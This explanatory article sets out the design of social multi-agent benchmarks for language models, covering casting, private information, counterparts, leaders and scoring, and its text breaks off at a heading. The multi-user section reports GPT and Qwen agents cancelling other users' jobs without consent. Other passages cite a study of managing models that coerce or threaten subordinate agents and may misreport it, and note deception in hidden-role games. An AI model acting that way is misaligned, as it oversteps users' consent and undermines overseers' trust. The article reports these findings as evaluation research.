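# Designing social multi-agent benchmarks: roles, hidden goals, counterparts, turn-taking, memory and stopping rules

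## What a social multi-agent benchmark fixes, and what its score measures

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets researchers compare AI systems. Most benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots, are fixed sets of questions, and a scorer checks the model's answers against a key or a rubric. A social multi-agent benchmark places the system under test among other participants. The designers give each participant a role, a goal and some information the others may lack, and let them talk, bargain or work together until a rule ends the exchange. The system being scored is the focal agent. Every other participant is a counterpart, which can be a model, a scripted program or a person. An episode is one complete run, from the first turn to the stopping rule.

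Unlike in a question set, the focal agent's own moves change what it faces next. Question 12 of an exam stays the same whatever the candidate wrote for question 11, but a buyer who opens at $85 when haggling over a chair never finds out that the seller would have taken $72. Two agents that enter the same benchmark therefore start from the same position but may have very little in common after that.

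Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, build a definition on this dependence. They treat any evaluation as a mapping E: X → Y, where X is the evidence the evaluator admits and Y is the resulting judgments. In a question set, X holds final answers. They call an evaluation interactive when X includes trajectories from consequential interaction and E turns those trajectories into judgments about how the whole system performed. A trajectory is the full record of an episode, made up of its messages, actions, changes of state and outcome. A dialogue whose later prompts were written in advance is not consequential, however many turns it has, because nothing the agent does alters those prompts. Private reasoning of any length doesn't count either, and nor do tool calls that change neither the evidence nor the state. A short task can qualify if a single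 result changes what follows.

### One episode of SOTOPIA

A good deal of later work follows the pattern of *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a text environment in which two agents play characters with private goals. In one scenario, an antique chair is for sale on a patio for $100.

The harness, the software that runs the episodes, starts with the scenario and two characters from a pool of 40, each with an occupation, a personality and a secret. Both agents read the shared context, but each sees only its own goal. The buyer's is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. How much they know about each other depends on their relationship. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see the whole profile except the secret, acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing. The agents then alternate. At each turn, the model receives the scenario, its character and the history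 so far, and chooses to speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when an agent leaves or after 20 turns, a limit Zhou and colleagues chose because people could normally finish most of the tasks within it. A judge, which was the model GPT-4 in 2023, then rates each agent on seven dimensions, including goal completion from 0 to 10.

The environment has 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters each, which makes 450 tasks, and the team ran every pairing of four models on them. GPT-4 averaged 7.62 on goal completion, GPT-3.5 6.45, Llama-2-70b-chat 5.38 and MPT-30b-chat 4.10. Llama-2 had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on various static question sets, so its lower score here was some evidence that results on such sets do not carry over to interaction.

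Those models are long obsolete, but the format is still in use. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, ran their experiments on SOTOPIA's hard subset in November 2026. *SocialVeil* (2026) lists extensions that add interactive training (SOTOPIA-π), finer reward signals (SOTOPIA-RL) and memory that connects one event to the next (LIFELONG-SOTOPIA). "SOTOPIA-hard" meant 20 tasks in 2023 but means 70 tasks across 14 scenarios in the study by Chen and colleagues, so the scores reported under that label come from different tests.

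### The parts of a specification

Another laboratory would need much more than the scenario text to rerun the antique-chair episode and get a comparable score. Nine settings determine what can happen in an episode and what its score means.

| Part | What it settles | SOTOPIA in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How many take part, and whether each is a model, a script or a person | Two; models, with people in some runs |
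| Roles | The positions in the scenario, their powers, and who fills them | Two characters, such as buyer and seller |
| Information | Which facts everyone has and which only some have | Shared context; the view of the other's profile depends on the relationship |
| Goals and constraints | What each party is after, and which limits bind it | One private goal per character, in plain words |
| Counterparts | Which agents the focal agent meets | Each of the four models in turn |
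| Turn protocol | Who may act when, and having seen what | Strict alternation, five types of move |
| Memory | What carries over within and between episodes | The history of the current episode |
| Stopping rule | When the episode ends | Someone leaves, or 20 turns pass |
| Scoring | How a trajectory becomes a number | Seven ratings from a model judge |

The parts of a benchmark's design depend on one another. For example, a limit of twenty turns is generous for two parties who alternate, but it gives ten parties only two turns each.

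Xuan and colleagues give nearly the same list. They want designers of multi-agent benchmarks to state who holds which role, how information differs between the parties, how counterparts behave, what agents remember, how turns pass, when an episode stops, and which goals or constraints stay hidden. Their more general advice to name the evaluated system and the dimensions judged covers participants and scoring. They also want group success reported separately from measures of the trajectory. They object that existing benchmarks, including SOTOPIA, often reduce an interaction to aggregate success or a judge's preference, and leave fairness and recovery from misunderstanding unspecified. One way to provide this information is a simulation card, a short record of the settings that accompanies the scores.

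### A chair for sale

A sale simpler than SOTOPIA's lets us change one setting at a time and see the effect. A seller has a used chair and should accept no less than $70. A buyer wants it and should pay no more than $90. These limits are their reservation values, the worst outcome each should accept rather than walk away. Each party knows only its own limit. A sale at any price from $70 to $90 creates $20 of value, and the price they negotiate determines each party's share.

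In the basic version, the focal agent buys a chair from one fixed model. The buyer speaks first, the two alternate, and each sees every message so far but nothing from earlier episodes. The episode ends when both confirm the same price, when one of them leaves, or after 20 turns. At an agreed price p, the buyer scores (90 − p)/20 and the seller scores (p − 70)/20. Without a deal, both score 0. A sale at $78 gives the buyer 0.6 and the seller 0.4. A buyer who agrees to $95 scores −0.25, which is rightly worse than making no deal.

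The antique chair is a different problem because $80 and $90 are targets, the prices the buyer and seller hope for, and no price meets both. Scoring against targets can penalize a buyer for a deal worth making. For a price-haggling task, Chen and colleagues compute the buyer's margin as (m − p)/(m − t), where p is the price paid, t is the buyer's target and m is the midpoint between the two targets. They give 0 to an episode without a deal. For the antique chair, m is $85, so a purchase at $82 earns 0.6 and a purchase at $88 earns −0.6. A buyer who walked away would therefore outscore one who paid $88, although nothing in the scenario makes the chair worth less than $88 to that buyer. If the margin were measured from the buyer's reservation value instead, a score of 0 would mean the buyer did no better than walking away.

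### The score as an expected value

One run of the chair sale gives one number. A benchmark's headline figure is an average over many runs, and that average estimates an expected value:

V(a) = Σ P(s) · P(k | s) · P(c | s, k) · E[ g(T) | a, s, k, c, h ]

The sum runs over scenarios s, castings k and counterparts c. A casting assigns agents to roles, so k determines whether the focal agent a buys or sells. The P terms weight each scenario, casting and counterpart by how often it occurs. T is the trajectory, and g is the scoring rule that converts it into a number. The scenario includes the information, goals and constraints, while h covers the remaining rules (turn protocol, memory, stopping rule) and the harness that applies them. The expectation E averages over chance, since a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently on each run.

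This structure is older than language-model agents. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) defines social intelligence as a weighted sum of an agent's expected average reward over environments, the slots it can occupy in each environment, and line-ups of the other agents. The definition treats turn order, observation and length as part of the environment. Separating them as h lets a study change them while keeping every scenario.

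Changing any term can change V(a), even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent, as buyer, gets the chair for $74 from a yielding seller, which scores 0.8, and for $86 from a firm one, which scores 0.2. If the two sellers appear equally often, V(a) is 0.5. If the yielding seller appears nine times in ten, V(a) is 0.74. With the sellers equally likely again, V(a) falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if the agent plays the seller in half the episodes and averages 0.3 in that role. It also falls to 0.4 if the agent plays only the buyer but every episode stops after four turns, because the slow bargaining with the firm seller then never reaches a deal and scores 0.

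Real results also depend on the partner. Zhou and colleagues found that a weak partner can make the model it talks to perform worse. In a scenario about finding a mutual friend, Llama-2 kept failing to answer GPT-4's questions, GPT-4 tried to steer it back, and neither reached the goal. The partner can even change which of two models scores higher. GPT-3.5 outscored Llama-2 across the dimensions except when the partner was MPT, the weakest of the four models.

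Self-play is the special case in which the counterpart term P(c | s, k) puts all its weight on a copy of the agent, so two agents under comparison never face the same opponent. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) keeps SOTOPIA's 450 tasks and 20-turn cap and reports results for both self-play and play against a fixed GPT-4o partner, with two runs per task against GPT-4o to balance the speaking order. The two sets of results estimate different quantities. *SocialRL* (2026) reports a separate result for each pairing of agent and opponent, which takes more space but hides less of the variation between opponents.

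A benchmark needs repeated runs to measure how much its scores vary by chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits a benchmark score into components for the system, the test item, the judge and the repeated run, plus their interactions. With one run per combination, no calculation can separate run-to-run noise from the three-way interaction of system, item and judge, so the study uses three runs. Only adding judges, not items, reduces the error from a judge who happens to favor one system. The same should hold for counterparts. A thousand chair sales against one seller give a precise estimate of how the agent fares against that seller, but almost no information about how it would fare against others.

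### Competence claims

A competence claim states whom an agent can deal with, in what task, and under which conditions. For the chair sale with two equally frequent sellers, an accurate claim would be that the agent captures about half of the available surplus from these two sellers when it is a buyer with a private limit and the two sides alternate for up to 20 turns. "The agent negotiates well" is a much broader claim, and the episodes support it only if the sampled sellers, roles and rules fairly represent the ones the reader has in mind.

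Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define social intelligence as a relative property, which is undefined until someone specifies the other agents and the range of environments. They also point out that the presence of other agents does not by itself make a setting social. If the seller in the chair sale posted a price of $80 and ignored every message, the sale would still have two participants, but it would only test whether the buyer can read the price.

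SOTOPIA compared GPT-4 with people on 20 hard tasks. GPT-4 scored 4.85 for goal completion with human partners, and people scored 6.15 with one another. Tasks and type of partner match, so the gap supports a claim about GPT-4 and people on those tasks. However, the comparison is tilted against GPT-4 because Zhou and colleagues picked the tasks for being hard for it. The samples were also small (20 episodes between people, 40 between a person and the model). The larger drop, from GPT-4's overall 7.62 to 4.85, is harder to interpret because tasks and partners changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

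Researchers disagree about whether a competence claim should cover conduct as well as results. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo count only performance, so in their sense a generous, open agent that earns little is sociable but not socially intelligent. Xuan and colleagues hold that an agent that reaches its objective by confusing its counterpart has not shown the same competence as one that coordinates openly. In the formula, the two views differ over g. If g depends only on the final price, the honest buyer and the one who lied about a rival offer get the same score for the same price. The second view seems better wherever somebody would mind the lie, but it requires a scoring rule that covers the whole trajectory.

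### Cost, and the model inside the system

This averaging is expensive. Running SOTOPIA's 450 tasks with two castings, four counterparts and three repeats takes 10,800 episodes for a single agent. Chen and colleagues needed 15,678 for two models under three conditions in four environments. Xuan and colleagues concede that the expense may favor large laboratories. They argue that the choice of evaluation should depend on the claim being tested. Where a fixed input and a final answer provide enough evidence, a question set is cheaper and easier to reproduce, and should be kept. They add that many evaluations already generate logs, tool calls and edited files but discard them, so judging the trajectory may need no new runs. This only partly helps social benchmarks. Researchers can rescore stored transcripts for broken promises, for example, but can't use them to see how a different seller would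 have replied.

The other common complaint is that an interactive score mixes the model with the scaffold around it (prompts, memory, tools and the code that coordinates them). Xuan and colleagues agree that it does but don't consider this a defect, since people usually deploy the assembled system. They ask authors to say whether their claims are about the model or the whole system. A comparison of models needs to use the same, fully described scaffold for all of them, whereas the scaffold is part of what the benchmark evaluates when it compares complete agents. *UniACE* (2026) reaches a similar view from case studies of tool-using agents, in which the framework, the environment and the information that tools returned jointly determined the final score.

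Chen and colleagues measured this effect on social tasks. They kept model parameters, goals, counterparts and permitted actions fixed and changed how the dialogue reached the model. The model now spoke through tool calls, received its counterpart's replies as tool results, and could still see its earlier reasoning. Mean goal scores on SOTOPIA's hard tasks rose from 8.19 to 8.66 for Qwen3.8-Flash and from 8.09 to 8.41 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Keeping the earlier reasoning in an ordinary conversation did not help Qwen (8.01), so the tool format itself seems to matter. The share of episodes in which Qwen hit the turn limit also fell, from 24.0% to 3.1%.

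A scaffold can also favor some models over others, even when every model uses the same one. In ordinary conversation, DeepSeek led Qwen by 8.02 to 7.92 when neither model reasoned before answering, and Qwen led by 8.19 to 8.09 when both did. A gap of 0.10 is about the size of the spread between repeats, so neither order is firm. Still, a ranking from a single scaffold describes how models perform in that scaffold, so it should be reported with the scaffold as well as the counterparts.

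## Roles: who is cast as what

The seller in the chair sale differs from the buyer in what it can do, what it knows and what it wants. A scenario writer could also give the seller a distinct character, such as a stubborn old dealer. Because a role usually combines powers, information, a goal and a character, the role an agent is assigned can partly determine its score before the conversation starts.

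### Powers, information, goal and persona

A role's powers are the moves it allows. Both parties to the chair sale can propose a price, accept one or leave. In a larger group, one member may hold a veto, a vote or the right to commit everyone else. The role's information is what its player can read, and its goal is the outcome the player should pursue. Its persona is the character the player should adopt, with a name, a temperament and a way of talking.

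Suppose the focal agent's score averages 0.6 as seller and 0.4 as buyer. The seller's prompt describes a stubborn dealer and lists what similar chairs sold for last month, while the buyer's prompt describes an easygoing student and has no price list. The gap of 0.2 could come from the list, the characters or selling itself. Rerunning the episodes with the list in both prompts isolates the list's effect. If the gap falls to 0.05, the list accounted for most of it, at least with those two characters. Testing every combination of four settings with two values each requires 2⁴ = 16 versions of a scenario. Changing one setting at a time requires only five, including the base version, but misses interactions, such as a price list that helps only a stubborn seller.

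Persona needs particular care because it can conflict with the goal. For example, a prompt might instruct the seller to get a good price but also describe it as easygoing and hating to argue about money. An agent that plays the part might sell the chair for $72 and score 0.1, while one that ignores the description and holds out for $84 scores 0.7. The score then depends on how much money an agent will give up to stay in character, which is closer to a test of acting than of bargaining.

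SOTOPIA's judge rates believability and goal completion separately, according to the summary in *How Social is It?* (Wu, Xiong and Deng, 2025). Believability covers how natural the behavior seems and how well it fits the character's profile. Reporting the two ratings separately is useful because an average lets a convincing performance make up for a poor deal. A bargaining benchmark would do better with plain role descriptions and no temperament. If the personas matter to the test, every model should play each of them, and running the same scenarios without personas shows how much the personas lower scores. *AMONGAGENTS* (2024), an early language-model version of the game Among Us, varied personality within each side, which at least stops personality and side from changing together.

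### How casting can decide a ranking

Role advantage is the edge a role gives to whoever plays it. It is clear in hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Among Us and Avalon, where a few players secretly form one side and the rest try to find them by talking and voting.

Take two equally skilled models, A and B, and a game in which the informed side wins 60% of the time. If the organizers cast A on that side in 80% of games, A's expected win rate is

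0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

and B wins the other 44%. Casting alone has produced a lead of twelve percentage points. More generally, let c be the share of games in which A has the favored side and w the share that side wins. The gap between two equal models is then (2c − 1)(2w − 1), which vanishes at c = 1/2 whatever w is. Playing more games does not help, because it only makes the estimate of 56% more precise.

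Unequal casting can also make the better model look worse. Suppose model A beats model B in 65% of games when A has the informed side and in 45% when B has it. If each model gets the informed side equally often, A wins 55% of games. If A gets it in only one game out of five, A wins 49% and looks slightly worse than B.

Real games are often this lopsided, although the informed side doesn't always have the advantage. In *Among Them* (2025), the ordinary crew won 388 of 640 games (60.6%) against the hidden impostors. In *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), GPT-5-mini played both sides of three such games, and the uninformed majority won between 63% and 67% of the time. The largest advantage is in *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026), which adds a Jester, a player who wins by getting voted out. Across 60 games with three models, the Jester won 60–70% of the time and the Werewolves never more than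 20%. A model that played the Jester more often than its rivals would look more skilled than it is.

### Every model in every role

The remedy is to have each model play every role in every scenario, as often as the other models do and against the same opponents. The roles need not be evenly split. In a four-player game with one impostor, random seating makes each model the impostor in about a quarter of its games. This treats the models equally, but about three quarters of the games in each overall win rate are then played in the majority role, so the results should also give a win rate for each role.

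He et al. built their SocialGym tournament on this principle. Ten models played 22 games whose outcomes follow from the rules, taking every role but never playing against themselves. In the six hidden-role games, one model fills all the seats on a side. Each pair of models meets six times per game, three times in each arrangement. Each model then gets one Elo rating for the majority side and another for the minority, both chess-style scores computed from who beats whom.

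The two ratings can be far apart. In Resistance, where players form teams for missions while hidden Spies try to sabotage them, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of all ten models on the Resistance side (1296) but only a middling one as a Spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest rating on the Resistance side (603) but was almost as good a Spy as GPT-5-mini (1050). A single rating for the whole game would hide how close the two models are as Spies. Both models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

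An average over roles can also hide the effect of an intervention. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini wrote itself a strategy guide from practice across several games. The guide lowered its average rating by only 25 points, but that average combined a 97-point fall on the majority side with a 47-point rise on the minority side, though the interval for the rise includes zero.

In *Among Them*, too, the best model depended on the role. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the best impostor, with 41 wins in 80 games, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the best crew member, with 64 in 80. Mirakhor (2026) asked players for their beliefs at fixed points in more than 8,700 games of Among Us, covering 21 model families. Ratings based on win rates tracked how well models detected impostors but did not track how well they deceived as impostors at all. *WOLF*, by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, avoids this problem in Werewolf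 by measuring deception and its detection separately.

He et al. estimate a role's advantage by having every player move at random, which shows how far the rules alone favor one side. This estimate needs some caution because the advantage can change with skill. In their version of Werewolf, Villagers who vote at random pick a Werewolf 43% of the time, while GPT-5-mini does so 77% of the time. Games in which copies of one model play both sides better estimate the advantage at that model's skill level, but they can't rank the model against others.

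Equal role counts may not be enough if players remember earlier games. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) studied repeated games of Avalon and found that agents described the same player as "subtle" when evil and "straightforward" when good. High-reputation players received 45.6% more team invitations. A model that plays its first ten games as evil and its next ten as good may therefore be treated differently from one that does the reverse. In that case, organizers should balance the order of roles or clear memories between games.

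### The Impostor Game

Most hidden-role games give the hidden side extra powers, such as the Werewolves' ability to remove a player each night. In the Impostor Game, from Fu's *Who's the Impostor?*, the impostor differs from the other players almost only in the information it receives. Three of the four players get the same word, such as "coffee", and the impostor gets a related one, such as "tea". The players describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Fu ran 90,720 games with nine models in five modes, randomizing the speaking order to separate the effects of role from those of speaking position.

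Impostors won between 27.8% and 69.0% of the time, depending on the conditions and on who was playing, so it makes little sense to correct every score by one fixed "impostor advantage". Models that were better at spotting the impostor tended to have better outcomes (a correlation of about 0.61), but the evidence is too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.17).

Position in the group was a much better predictor. Fu treats the votes as a network of links between players and measures how central each player is. Centrality correlated at about 0.87 with coalition efficiency, the study's measure of realized influence. The votes that form the network also decide the game, so part of this correlation may be built in. The correlation doesn't establish that moving a weak model to the center would make it influential. It does show that a model's influence on a vote depends on how the others align, which can't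 be measured by testing the model alone.

In one comparison, players coordinated less well in team-aware play than in team-blind play, even though team-aware play gave them more information. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that adding a fact to a role makes it easier.

### One agent per user, or one agent for all

Shared budgets and calendars let researchers choose how many agents hold a power and whom each agent serves. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran up to five frontier models in 77 scenarios across four environments, as part of an Anthropic fellowship program. In each scenario, several users want something from a resource that can't satisfy them all. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, serves every user. In the second, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. In the third, the agents are separate but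 can't send messages. In November 2026, Paliskara and colleagues announced the release of three of the environments, with 74 scenarios, as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

The main results for two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were as follows.

| Environment | What the users share | What the score measures | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team that can talk (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
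| API key | An overnight budget for AI computing jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merge queue | Machines that test code before a release | Value of the code released, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |
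| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | Whether the result honors one user's explicit request | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

Teams that could not talk did far worse with the API budget, at 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5's silent teams did better than its talking teams (81.0% against 69.5% on the episodes both ran).

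A coordinator differs from a team member in several ways at once: it reads every request, can act on all of them, and works for everybody. The table therefore doesn't isolate how much teamwork lowers performance. The follow-up experiments separate some of these differences.

Scattering the facts across calls hurt some models' teams much more than others. In half of the clinic scenarios, each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over two to five calls. GPT-5.6-sol's teams nearly matched their coordinator when the facts came together (92.8% against 96.8%) but fell far behind when they were scattered (56.9% against 92.6%). Opus 5's teams trailed by 12 points in the first case and 14 in the second, so scattered facts can't explain much of their shortfall. In 80% of the scattered cases that they missed, some agent had every urgent fact by the end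 of the episode, but the patient still had no timely appointment. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on what other callers said and to book before ending the call, the two models' teams rose to 95.3% and 91.8%, each above its own coordinator. This comparison somewhat favors the teams because the coordinators worked without these instructions.

The models also used the same powers differently. Any agent in the API environment could cancel or shrink another user's jobs. The GPT and Qwen agents did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, Sonnet 5 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never. Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. Ranking models by total value would therefore reward behavior that the affected users would object to.

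#### Team size

In the API environment, the share of agents that ever acted fell as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. It dropped from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size alone does not explain the decline. Lower participation was associated with lower scores.

Serving more people is hard for a single agent too. In *Org-Agent* (2026), a plain agent using GPT-4o-mini lost 1.75 points for each additional user on a queueing task and 4.58 on a meeting task. An agent designed for organizations lost 0.35 and 1.67 points on the same tasks. A fair comparison between teams and coordinators has to hold the number of users constant, as Paliskara and colleagues do within each scenario.

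#### A leader, or just a list of priorities

The API experiments added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the leader could change jobs, while in the other the leader advised and all the agents kept their tools. Whatever the number of agents, both versions scored higher than teams without a leader, with gains of between 13 and 57 percentage points on the scale where 100% is the best possible score, so a leader helped even without exclusive power to change jobs. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, the teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

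These leaders also had a brief telling them to treat all the jobs as one portfolio and not to split the budget evenly. The merge queue results suggest fairly clearly that the brief helped more than the position. On the hardest scenario, leaderless teams reached 65% of the best plan with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5. Adding a leader without guidance lowered this to 38% and 44%. Telling every agent the release manager's order of priorities, with no leader, raised Opus 5 to 97%. Sonnet 5 reached 67% with the order alone and 95% when the agents were also told to drop the last item. These versions ran at most five times per scenario, so small differences mean little, but the rise from 65% to 97% is large. The coordinator, which did not have the list of priorities, reached 79%.

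In the personal assistant environment, having a leader made almost no difference. The researchers reran failed team episodes and let only the leader place the order. With Opus 5, the team honored the request 47.4% of the time in these reruns, compared with 45.5% in plain reruns. The problem was that agents often placed the order before the relevant message reached them. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%.

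Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a case where a named responsibility did matter. In two software projects and ten consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less often for safety failures in the whole system than single agents did, and they were more likely to explain problems away or treat them as someone else's concern. Appointing one agent as safety lead reliably fixed this, as did having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements, but group chats and mutual criticism did not. As in the merge queue, a written document could achieve much of what one might credit to a leader. A benchmark that gives an agent the title "team leader" should therefore state which powers, facts and instructions come with it.

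### What one role can show

Many benchmarks test a model in only one role. Wu and colleagues, for example, always make it the agent that serves several people, as at a parent–teacher conference. It has to choose whom to address next, find a suitable opening and keep the conversation going. A high score is evidence about the model as that kind of assistant, but provides little evidence of how it would act as a parent who wants something from the school or a principal who can refuse.

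Testing a model in only one role is fine if it will only ever fill that role. A company that deploys a sales agent has little reason to test it as a buyer. But the missing roles matter for broader claims about negotiation or teamwork, especially roles with power over others. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* studies whether a model in charge negotiates with, coerces or threatens agents that do not comply, and whether it reports this honestly to a person. Researchers can't observe this behavior in a benchmark that always casts the model as the subordinate.

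*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams of agents tended to average expert and non-expert opinions, and did so more as the teams grew. They had more trouble making use of the expert than identifying it. Averaging also made the teams more robust to hostile members, so deferring to experts is not always better than compromising. In a benchmark, a strong model can look mediocre when its teammates outvote it. Casting each model as the expert in some runs and a non-expert in others would show whether it persuades others when it knows more and gives way when it knows less.

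A model that does well under a manager may do badly among equals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as efficient when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but as struggling with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

There is less direct evidence on agents that drift out of their roles. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists role confusion among the recurring failures in long collaborative tasks. A final score alone can't identify it, since a seller who starts arguing for the buyer's price may score the same as a weak negotiator. The trajectory can help distinguish them, because a weak seller concedes while still asking for more, whereas a confused one gives reasons to lower the price.

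## Private information: who knows what

A seller agent that starts arguing for the buyer's price may have lost track of its role, or it may have read the buyer's instructions because the harness put them in the wrong prompt. Readers can't tell which happened from the transcript unless the designers wrote down what each party was supposed to know.

### A table of facts

Private information is what some participants know and others don't, and this difference is called information asymmetry. A table with a row for each fact and a column for each participant is a simple way to record who knows what. The table below adds two facts to the chair sale, an old repair and the price of a similar chair.

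| Fact | Buyer | Seller | What each knows about the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chair is for sale | Knows | Knows | Each knows that the other knows |
| The seller's limit is $70 | Doesn't know | Knows | The buyer knows that the seller has a limit |
| The buyer's limit is $90 | Knows | Doesn't know | The seller knows that the buyer has a limit |
| One leg has an old repair | Doesn't know | Knows | The buyer has no idea that there is a repair to ask about |
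| A similar chair sold nearby for $75 | Knows | Knows | Each thinks that the other doesn't know |

The last column affects what a participant will think to ask. A buyer who knows that the seller has a limit can probe for it, but will learn of the repair only if the buyer asks a general question about the chair's condition or the seller volunteers the information. In the bottom row, both parties know the same fact, but what each believes the other knows still matters. A seller who realized that the buyer had heard about the $75 sale would be unlikely to open at $95.

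The harness has to enforce this table. In the environment described in *Echoing* (2025), the agents exchange only messages, and neither can read the other's tools, tool results, utility calculations or reasoning.

### One writer or two agents

In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of removing the information asymmetry between agents. They ran 450 simulations, one per SOTOPIA task, for each model in each setting. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

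The study compared three modes. In the script mode, one model received both characters' profiles and goals and generated the whole conversation in one go. In the agents mode, a separate agent played each character and was given only that character's goal. The "mindreaders" mode also used separate agents, but each had access to the other's goal and secrets. GPT-4 rated goal completion, as in the original SOTOPIA study.

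| Model | Separate agents | Agents who read each other's goals | One writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

The middle column shows how much of the single writer's lead over separate agents comes from access to the other side's information. For Mixtral, that access accounts for 0.81 of the 0.91 points. For GPT-3.5, it accounts for only 0.50 of 1.49, so most of the lead came from something else, perhaps from not having to persuade anybody. The mindreaders knew each other's goals but didn't know that their own goals were known, because their sample prompt shows an agent both goals but still says that its own is visible only to itself.

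The extra information helped most when the characters wanted the same thing. In one set of scenarios, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Each has a list of friends and is told not to simply recite the names. Mindreaders did about as well as the single writer, and both did much better than ordinary agents. The single writer tended to use its knowledge of both lists, first mentioning the mutual friend's name 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate agents. In one script, a character almost immediately asks a stranger about Jacob, the only name on both lists.

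In the bargaining scenarios, separate agents did not match the single writer even when they could read each other's goals. Scripted conversations ended in a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for conversations between separate agents. The higher rate doesn't necessarily reflect better bargaining, because a writer who controls both characters can make either of them give in.

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on 1,252 scripted conversations from 269 new scenarios. When separate agents played the characters, the fine-tuned model scored 7.93, up from 6.95 but below the script mode's 8.44. The agents barely improved at finding mutual friends. They had learned to name a friend early, but lacked the knowledge that made the guess correct in the scripts. In bargaining, their deal rate rose from 30% to 93%, which the researchers attribute to an agreeable style rather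 than better negotiation. The conversations also became more natural, and human raters no longer clearly preferred the scripts.

A score from a single-writer simulation is therefore poor evidence that an agent can deal with someone whose private information it can't see. Readers also can't always tell which mode a study used. Zhou and colleagues had to check the code for *Generative Agents*, a well-known 2023 simulation of a small town, and found that an early version worked much like their script mode. Their proposed simulation card has a field for reporting the mode.

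### Hidden profiles

Most of the evidence on newer models comes from tasks in which a group has to pool facts. The classic design is the hidden profile, which the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, must choose between options X and Y, and every fact counts equally.

| Facts | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three good facts about X | Knows | Knows | Knows |
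| Two good facts about Y | Knows | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Two other good facts about Y | Doesn't know | Knows | Doesn't know |
| Two further good facts about Y | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Knows |
| Good facts known, X against Y | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |

Each of them prefers X, but together they have six facts in favor of Y and only three in favor of X. If each person mentions just one private fact, everyone will know four facts in favor of Y, and all three should switch. But if they discuss only the facts they all share, they will agree on X and probably feel confident about it.

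*Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis, which found that human groups discussed information everyone had much more than information only one member had, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

### Full information and no communication

A vote for X doesn't by itself show that the group failed to share. Its members might have heard every fact and weighed them badly. Two control conditions help to separate these explanations. In the full-information control, an agent receives all the facts at the start. In the no-communication control, each agent decides using only its own facts. The share of the possible benefit that the group obtained by communicating is then

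(distributed − none) / (full − none)

where "distributed" is the score when the facts start out divided and the agents can talk. If agents are right 30% of the time without communication, 45% after discussion and 85% with full information, the ratio is 15/55, or about 0.27. Discussion recovered roughly a quarter of what perfect sharing could have added.

The three scores should appear alongside the ratio because the ratio becomes unstable when the controls are close together. With controls at 80% and 85%, a change of one percentage point in the distributed score moves the ratio by 0.2. A negative ratio means that talking lowered the score.

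The ratio works better for teams with a common aim than for bargaining. In the chair sale, the buyer's and seller's scores add up to 1 whenever they make a deal. An agent that plays both roles against itself will average 0.5 per deal however much it knows, so full information can raise its overall average only by producing more deals. Showing each party the other's limit also removes a large part of the task, which is finding out that limit.

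### HiddenBench

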